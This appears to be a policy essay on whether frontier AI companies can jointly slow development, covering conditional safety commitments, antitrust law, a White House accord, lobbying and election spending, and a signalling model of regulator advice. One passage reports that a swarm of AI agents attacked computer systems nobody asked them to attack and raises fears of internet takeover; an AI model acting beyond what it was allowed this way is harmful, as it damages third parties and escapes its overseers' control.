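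The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some precautions as recommendations for the industry. The company reasoned that these would protect society only if all the relevant organisations used them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but a model posed such a risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model would not meet that definition. xAI's August 2025 framework relied more on fixed test scores, such as a target for a model to answer dishonestly less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These targets don't change when a rival becomes careless, but xAI can change them at any time.

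OpenAI's clause is a conditional commitment that starts from a strict standard and lets the company relax it. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if its rivals prove careful. This gives rivals a slightly better incentive to improve their safety, since a company that does so might get Anthropic to match it. But Anthropic's promise requires evidence about all competitors with comparable models, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it.

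Clauses like these can also trigger one another. If a developer outside the group released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements. Google DeepMind could then point to two companies that no longer follow the common standard, and Meta could conclude that its own model added no unique danger. All three would have kept their promises, but their safeguards would be weaker. A binding rule would prevent this, because one company's breach wouldn't release the others from their duties.

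### From Davos to a plan for pacing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in favour of slowing down if every competitor did the same. But Amodei judged a slowdown fundamentally impossible that month, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

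In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on automating AI research. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require.

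The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown or any particular law. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including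 those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.
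3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

The first step, using evaluators, makes it easier for rivals to trust one another, which matters a great deal in the race models, but it doesn't slow anyone down. The second and third steps do, but Anthropic can't take either alone. Puel described the essay as the first commitment by a laboratory to unilateral measures of this kind, but thought the measures modest.

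Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, quickly welcomed the plan, and Hassabis also supported it. Endorsing it required little of them, since the demanding parts would begin only once others had agreed.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Within days, American competition specialists feared that the collective slowdown Amodei proposed would amount to an illegal agreement, as *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 19 September. Two days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business faced an antitrust suit. It alleges that they coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

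The main American law here is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Because this rule covers only agreements, a company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break it, even if it announces the delay and a rival then chooses to do the same.

Judges weigh the benefits and harms of many joint projects between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without doing so, because customers normally lose when competitors agree to produce less. If four AI companies agreed to release no new model for six months, their subscribers would keep paying the same price for older models. The companies would have to persuade a court that the pause was a safety measure and not a limit on output.

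In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that competitors couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was itself harmful. The AI companies' case for pacing is uncomfortably close to the society's, because it rests on the claim that competition makes them take too many risks. If the companies lost an antitrust case brought by private plaintiffs, the plaintiffs could collect three times their damages.

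The companies therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors.

Others replied that the companies didn't need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from collusion, or whether agencies needed to give clearer guidance. The Justice Department has a procedure for companies to ask whether it would sue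 over a planned collaboration, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. Existing law probably lets them share reports of dangerous incidents or methods for testing models, because such exchanges help make a better product and leave each company free to release when it likes. A shared minimum standard is legally riskier, especially if it keeps smaller competitors out. A shared limit on the speed of progress is the riskiest, and is the part of Amodei's plan that would do the most to slow the race. The critics are therefore largely right about safety talks but much less convincing about limiting the speed of progress.

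The companies could also lobby together for a speed limit without an antitrust exemption. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly petition the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress set the limit, each company would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law can therefore explain why the companies haven't signed a private pact, but not a failure to support binding rules.

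A rule would probably also serve the public better than an exemption. The race models suggest that companies setting the pace among themselves would probably still choose one too fast for the public. An exemption might also give them an excuse to limit competition in ways unrelated to safety.

### The government chooses self-regulation

President Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks didn't take up the proposal for a government-backed slowdown. On 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that Gan included in his model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms: companies should press ahead, project optimism and "police" themselves.

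The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. It partly overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan but contains none of the limits on speed that the second step would bring. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

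### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic has the best claim to having slowed down. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that this moved the start from November to January, and that Anthropic used the time to shift staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

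*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. This may be right for Anthropic, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But the delay could matter much less for the industry. If a rival's next model would have come out four weeks after Anthropic's, the delay holds back the most advanced model by only four weeks. If the rival was already ahead, the delay doesn't hold back the most advanced model at all. Part of the work would also make commercial sense even without concern for public safety, because better security protects Anthropic's models from theft by competitors.

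Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely capable AI. On that assumption, the 14-day waits Anthropic has adopted alone would add at most 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90-day waits Amodei recommends for everyone would add 12 to 18 months. In September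 Amodei had written that an extra year or two, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. The longer waits would just about provide that, but Anthropic's own waits would fall far short.

OpenAI showed signs of both restraint and racing on the day of the accord. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But delaying a share sale doesn't require delaying a model, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Basu also reports that OpenAI used its developer conference that day to launch products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

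Competition has also limited what outsiders can verify. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since publishing research methods could speed up the race. METR's access was still valuable, because METR saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions. But a rival deciding whether to slow down can't check most of the evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement.

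### Trapped by competition, or offering what others would refuse

The companies may be caught in the prisoner's dilemma that the race models describe, in which case only the state can free them, by binding them all. Or they may have made an offer they knew the government would decline, which would let them look responsible, keep racing, and blame Washington if something went wrong.

Much of the evidence fits both a company trapped by competition and one that is bluffing. Either would call for common limits while taking only small steps alone. The wording of the safety frameworks doesn't help much in telling them apart, because a company that never intended to slow down would also find it convenient to make its promises depend on its rivals.

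The timing is one reason to suspect a bluff. The companies had good reason to expect a refusal when they asked for help with a slowdown, because the administration wanted to speed AI up and Amodei was already unpopular with the president's supporters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. A shared slowdown could help preserve that lead. Karpf's main objection, though, is to letting the industry regulate itself, and it would apply even if Amodei were sincere.

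People who expect a proposal to be refused may still want it accepted. They often make proposals that the current government will reject, hoping to persuade the public or the next government. The employees' statement also makes a pure bluff less likely. More than a thousand people, including many researchers who had little to gain from a public relations exercise, signed it two months before Amodei's essay.

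Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity than any statement, because the company lost time by it. But the delay may have hurt the company less than it seems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies become interested in a practice once they lose candidates over it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a better reputation can make up for part of what a company loses by adopting a safety measure, and a modest delay might leave it no worse off.

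The two readings needn't apply equally to every company. Anthropic has let evaluators in and delayed a training run, which fits the first reading, although its 14-day wait suggests that it will make only limited sacrifices. For companies whose leaders have mainly endorsed the plan, there is little evidence so far for either reading.

We could learn more from what the companies do later. The easiest test is whether a company takes the first step of Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. A company can do this without waiting for rivals, asking for an exemption or giving up much of its lead, so competition is a poor excuse for one that has endorsed the plan but still refuses to take this step.

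A company could also make an offer that others can accept by asking Congress for a specific waiting period, say 60 days, for named kinds of models at every frontier developer, with inspections and penalties. Petitioning for a law would carry little antitrust risk. A trapped company should want this law, since it would remove the problem the company complains about. A bluffing company would prefer to keep its support general, or insist on conditions that nobody can meet, such as prior agreement by every country.

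The best test of the companies' offer to accept an enforceable limit will come when a refusal is no longer likely. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. The companies risked little by making the offer while the White House was sure to reject it, but they could be held to it once Congress might accept. If they still back an enforceable limit when a bill has the votes to pass, the case that they meant the offer will look much stronger, whereas the case that they were counting on a refusal will look stronger if they then call the limit premature, too strict or better left to voluntary standards.

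## How companies influence AI policy, and what they spend

AI companies help determine whether a safety bill that would bind them gets enough votes to pass. They lobby legislators, hire former officials and fund academic research, and some companies or their executives also spend money on election campaigns. American disclosure laws reveal a good deal about what they spend on lobbying and elections, but it is much harder to find out what that spending achieves.

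### The main channels

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Some of these target legislators and officials directly, while others work through people policymakers listen to, such as academics and journalists. The experts named these six most often.

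| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example in meetings and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping what researchers study and conclude | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers find out | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
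| Media capture | Shaping how journalists cover AI | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, but most did not think it had captured American AI policy yet. The counts show how many experts considered a channel relevant, not how well it works. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. Campaign donations and the hiring of former officials are missing from the top six, perhaps because the interviews took place about 18 months before the first big AI campaign group appeared.

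The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals between them. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether the result was capture.

Two years later, Birhane and colleagues looked for similar tactics in the news. They sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories, checked the scheme on 25 articles and applied it to 75 Reuters stories. Of the 249 instances they found, the most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and attempts to get around the law, including antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications for them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

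The study counts news reports rather than capture itself, so its ranking partly reflects what journalists cover. Journalists write many articles about a copyright lawsuit but none about a quiet meeting with a senator, which could help explain why getting around the law ranks so high. A company can also break copyright law without influencing a policymaker, so some of the 249 instances may have little to do with capture as defined here. Still, both studies found, using very different methods, that companies often try to shape the debate itself.

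### Access and the agenda

Lobbyists meet legislators and their aides, comment on drafts and sometimes write proposals themselves. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures Wei and colleagues cite. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI by early 2026. Academics told the Associated Press that these lobbyists have an edge over impartial policy groups because they can present their visits as lessons in a fast-moving technology. That edge depends on companies knowing more about the technology than the government does.

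Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that in May 2026 the ITI Institute, an industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours and meetings with executives from several technology companies, including Dell, Google and Nvidia. The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after they returned, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would stop states from making new AI rules for three years. The institute's parent, a trade association whose members had lobbied for preemption of state AI rules, praised the draft.

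Despite the timing, the trip is more likely to have affected the bill's progress than its contents. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it probably existed before the aides left. It would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, although Shaw reports that the association and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. But the trip gave the companies three days with people who would help decide whether the bill advanced, and a small advocacy group would struggle to get the same access.

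Agenda-setting leaves even less evidence. If companies persuade legislators to spend a session on the burden of 50 different state laws, they benefit even if no bill passes, because the legislators have less time to consider whether dangerous models need testing before release. The justifications that Birhane and colleagues found similarly draw attention to a rule's burdens rather than the harms it might prevent.

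### What companies spend on lobbying

American law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

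The larger technology companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in that same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million that year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total.

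The spending figures in the next table are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The subjects come from filings for that quarter and the previous two. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Spotlight PA (2026) describe some of those filings.

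| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 | Some subjects of its lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $3.57 million | Online child safety, copyright, chips |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, copyright |
| Oracle | about $2 million | Power for data centres |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | National security, export controls, energy |
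| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing |

Counts of lobbying spending don't always agree. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their totals in the table add up to only $4.4 million. The counts may differ because they treat fees to outside lobbying firms differently. Those firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Much of that probably came from the same companies, so adding it to their totals would count some money twice.

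A more serious limitation of the totals is that a company reports one sum for all its lobbying and doesn't have to say which side it took on any subject. Meta's $26 million paid for work on child safety and privacy as well as AI, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it, if any, went towards weakening rules for frontier models. The companies' written comments to government agencies are better evidence of what they want.

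The newer companies account for most of the recent growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI and Anthropic both started from very little. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

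AI companies also face organised opponents with money. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A group representing songwriters and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both groups have a direct financial stake in how AI companies use music. People who might suffer in a future catastrophe have no comparable trade association, as Olson's theory of small and large groups would predict.

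### Moves between government and industry

Companies can gain influence by hiring former government officials, who know which aides draft which clauses and can call them. Officials who hope for a job in industry may also go easy on potential employers while still in office, though this motive is harder to observe than the hiring itself, which is usually public.

Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI Caucus, now heads the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government. Richard Burr, a former senator who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, works at the same firm. Cédric O was France's minister for digital policy before becoming a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer, as Birhane and colleagues note.

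Few people understand both AI and how a legislature works, so companies have good reason to hire those who do, even if they want nothing improper. Each time a company hires one of them from government, the government loses some of the expertise it needs to check companies' claims. These cases don't show that anyone made a decision in office to please a later employer. To test that, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined the industry with those of similar officials who didn't.

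### Research and the press

AI companies pay for a good deal of academic research. Birhane and colleagues describe company-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes, and professors who draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Companies also control much of the computing power and data that researchers need, so even an academic who takes no company money may depend on the companies' cooperation.

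Research funding counts as capture only if it changes what researchers conclude and those conclusions then change policy for the worse. Wei and colleagues make the same point about all indirect influence. Much of the evidence so far concerns who funds the research rather than either of these effects. Large technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on harms from algorithms, including the one where Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry. Sponsorship evidently didn't keep that paper out, but it could still affect which projects other researchers start.

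Evidence about the press has a similar weakness. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI, which found that journalists quoted company representatives far more than anyone else and that none of the 25 most-quoted people or organisations came from civil society. Another analysis found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. But reporters who cover a new product will naturally quote its maker. Quotation counts from articles about proposed laws would be better evidence of influence over policy.

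Critical coverage can also work against the companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million political donation after a staff backlash that their own publication, Transformer, had helped provoke with its reporting.

### The campaign groups

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. Some goes to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterms. It also says they copied the cryptocurrency industry's model, in which a group raises a very large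 fund, rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents to frighten the rest.

Leading the Future, the first large AI group, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

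Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Such a gift may still help the network's election efforts, because it pays for other work that donors would otherwise have to fund. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

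Two more groups appeared in 2026 and mainly attacked industry-friendly candidates. The Guardrails Alliance draws on AI employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together has Democratic donors. In October, Tomorrow Together bought $2.5 million of advertising against two Republican senators, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

Meta runs its own groups, which had announced plans to spend $65 million by February 2026, Sludge reports. Meta and Google also spent heavily on state elections in California, where technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars in total, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). The usual totals for AI election spending cover only races for Congress, so they leave out this state spending. That is a large omission because states have passed most American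 AI laws.

Gage counts $72.3 million of direct spending by AI groups on congressional races up to 6 November. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a count of $79 million across 68 seats by Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics. Both totals are less than the 11 largest technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025, which Sludge puts at more than $105 million.

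The amount a group says it has can be a poor guide to what it spends. Leading the Future claimed $125 million in February but had spent only about $28 million directly on races by mid-October, and it had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Some of the rest may have been pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone on staff, research and advertising that didn't name a candidate.

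### What happened in the midterms

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, doesn't share Leading the Future's views either. He had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

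The groups became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats.

| Group | Results in November |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
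| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $3.2 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. The Democratic opponent called Graham "Data Center Darline".

Win rates can be misleading because a group can raise its own by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the leading cryptocurrency group, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

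The same caution applies to the success of the groups that want regulation. Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts for the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, but that total includes Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of their ten separate targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose defeat can't be explained by a Democratic wave.

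Public First's results suggest that party mattered far more than AI money. The network backed candidates from both parties on the same issue, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. All three Leading the Future candidates who lost competitive races were also Republicans. In one Florida race, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both can be true, since many people who worry about AI would have voted for the same party anyway.

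### When rivals lobby together and when they split

Suppose a new rule would cost each of two competing companies 10. Neither would gain an advantage over the other, so both would oppose the rule, and they could share the cost of a trade association to fight it. Suppose instead that the rule would cost company A 10 and company B only 4, and that customers worth 7 would move from A to B. A would lose 17, while B would gain 3. B should then support the rule, but it would spend at most 3 to get it, while A would spend up to 17 to stop it.

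One company gains what the other loses when customers switch, so together they lose 14, the cost of complying. Companies are therefore likely to spend more in total opposing a costly rule than supporting it, even when they disagree about it. The exception is a rule that protects them from a danger they share, as in the race models.

The subjects companies report lobbying on fit this pattern fairly well. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Anthropic all lobby on energy because they need power for data centres. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all lobby on copyright, where a ruling that developers must pay for training data would cost each of them a great deal. Many companies also share an interest in federal preemption of state laws, because differing state laws raise costs for any company that sells nationwide.

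AI companies are divided over chip export rules. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and lose sales if the government bars chip exports to China. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the same restriction would hold back its Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial reason to support export controls in addition to any security concerns.

Companies can also try to make regulatory duties fall on other businesses instead of themselves. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study described efforts to shift duties from developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. Another described attempts to define the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source software broadly. A broad exemption would free companies that publish their models openly from many duties that would still apply to companies that keep theirs private.

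The industry is most visibly divided over safety rules for frontier models, with Anthropic funding one campaign network and OpenAI's president funding another. In races for Congress, the side that wanted more regulation spent about 60% more than the other side. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, as complaining that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is hard to accept given this spending.

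That is the opposite of what the example with two companies predicts, partly because many donors weren't companies protecting their profits. AI employees, teachers' unions and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen gave to groups that want more regulation. Anthropic's gift is harder to classify, because a company that expects to comply easily could gain from strict rules. Lobbying may still follow the prediction, but the disclosure reports contain too little about the companies' positions to check.

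Competition between AI companies gives executives a motive to fight safety rules, but it also gives employees some power to stop them. The companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can leave for a rival if they dislike what their leaders fund. Brockman's withdrawn donation would have nearly equalled the total that Leading the Future and its allies spent directly on races for Congress.

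### What the money bought

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that the heaviest spenders got results, citing federal support for building data centres and the end of a White House ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, whose lobbying budget had grown sevenfold, wanted the ban lifted. But the Trump administration already favoured rapid growth in AI and may have made both decisions without much persuasion. Neither decision settles what safety duties frontier developers should have.

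Companies may lobby more because they feel threatened, so a rise in spending doesn't show that they are getting the rules they want. POGO notes that the jump in lobbying in the third quarter came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. If companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, high spending will often coincide with stricter rules, even if lobbying has weakened those rules. Someone comparing spending with results could then mistakenly conclude that lobbying doesn't work.

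The election money seems to have bought very little so far. Leading the Future lost the competitive races it picked in November, and in New York it helped elect another supporter of regulation. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. One of its largest donors, the investor Ron Conway, reportedly regretted giving it money. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

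A group that spends $8 million against one state legislator also warns every other legislator considering an AI bill. This warning might be the spending's most important effect, but election results can't show it. Some legislators may have decided not to introduce a bill, and they would have had no reason to say so. Bores's defeat may have made the warning more frightening, even though the winner held similar views.

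The threat works only while politicians believe the money can beat them. White argues that the cryptocurrency groups owed much of their power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses in November have reduced it. Leading the Future probably has the same problem, but it still has more than $20 million and has promised to return in 2028.

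## How the knowledge gap gives companies influence, and how racing widens it

A regulator writing safety rules for frontier AI needs to know what the models can do, whether a proposed test would catch a danger, and what compliance would cost. AI companies can answer these questions better than anyone else, so regulators often have to rely on them. This knowledge gap lets a company influence a rule without bribing anyone or even lying. For example, if a company's new model passes seven safety tests and fails three, and the company reports only the passes, everything it says is true, but the regulator will think the model is safer than it is.

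A regulator that knew about all ten tests could ask for the missing results and treat a refusal as a bad sign, but it can't ask about tests it has never heard of.

### A model of advice from an interested expert

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much an expert can convey to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. In an AI version, the danger of a new model is a number d, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the company knows d. It can tell the regulator anything about d, and the regulator can't check whether it's true. The regulator wants a rule whose strictness equals d, while the company wants strictness of d − b, where b measures the conflict between them. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wants.

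Suppose b is 0.1. Then the company can't credibly report the exact danger. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company that knew the danger was 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the rule it wanted. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the company would report an even lower number.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is below or above a cutoff c. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. For the company to have no reason to lie on either side of the cutoff, the rule it wants at the cutoff must lie halfway between those two rules:

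c − b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7. The regulator sets strictness at 0.35 if the company reports a danger below 0.7, and at 0.85 if it reports one above 0.7. If the danger is 0.8, the company wants a strictness of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports a danger above 0.7.

As b grows, the company can credibly tell the regulator less. The last column below compares the regulator's expected loss with its loss if it had no advice.

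| Conflict b | The most the company can credibly say | Reduction in the regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87, or above 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.10 | Below or above 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0% |

In this model, if a company wants weak rules, the regulator learns less from its reassurances than from its warnings. With b = 0.2, a regulator that hears "above 0.9" knows almost exactly how dangerous the AI system is, while one that hears "below 0.9" can rule out very little. If the company instead wants strict rules, perhaps to keep out new competitors, its warnings are the vague messages. A regulator that can't tell which kind of company it faces will learn less from both.

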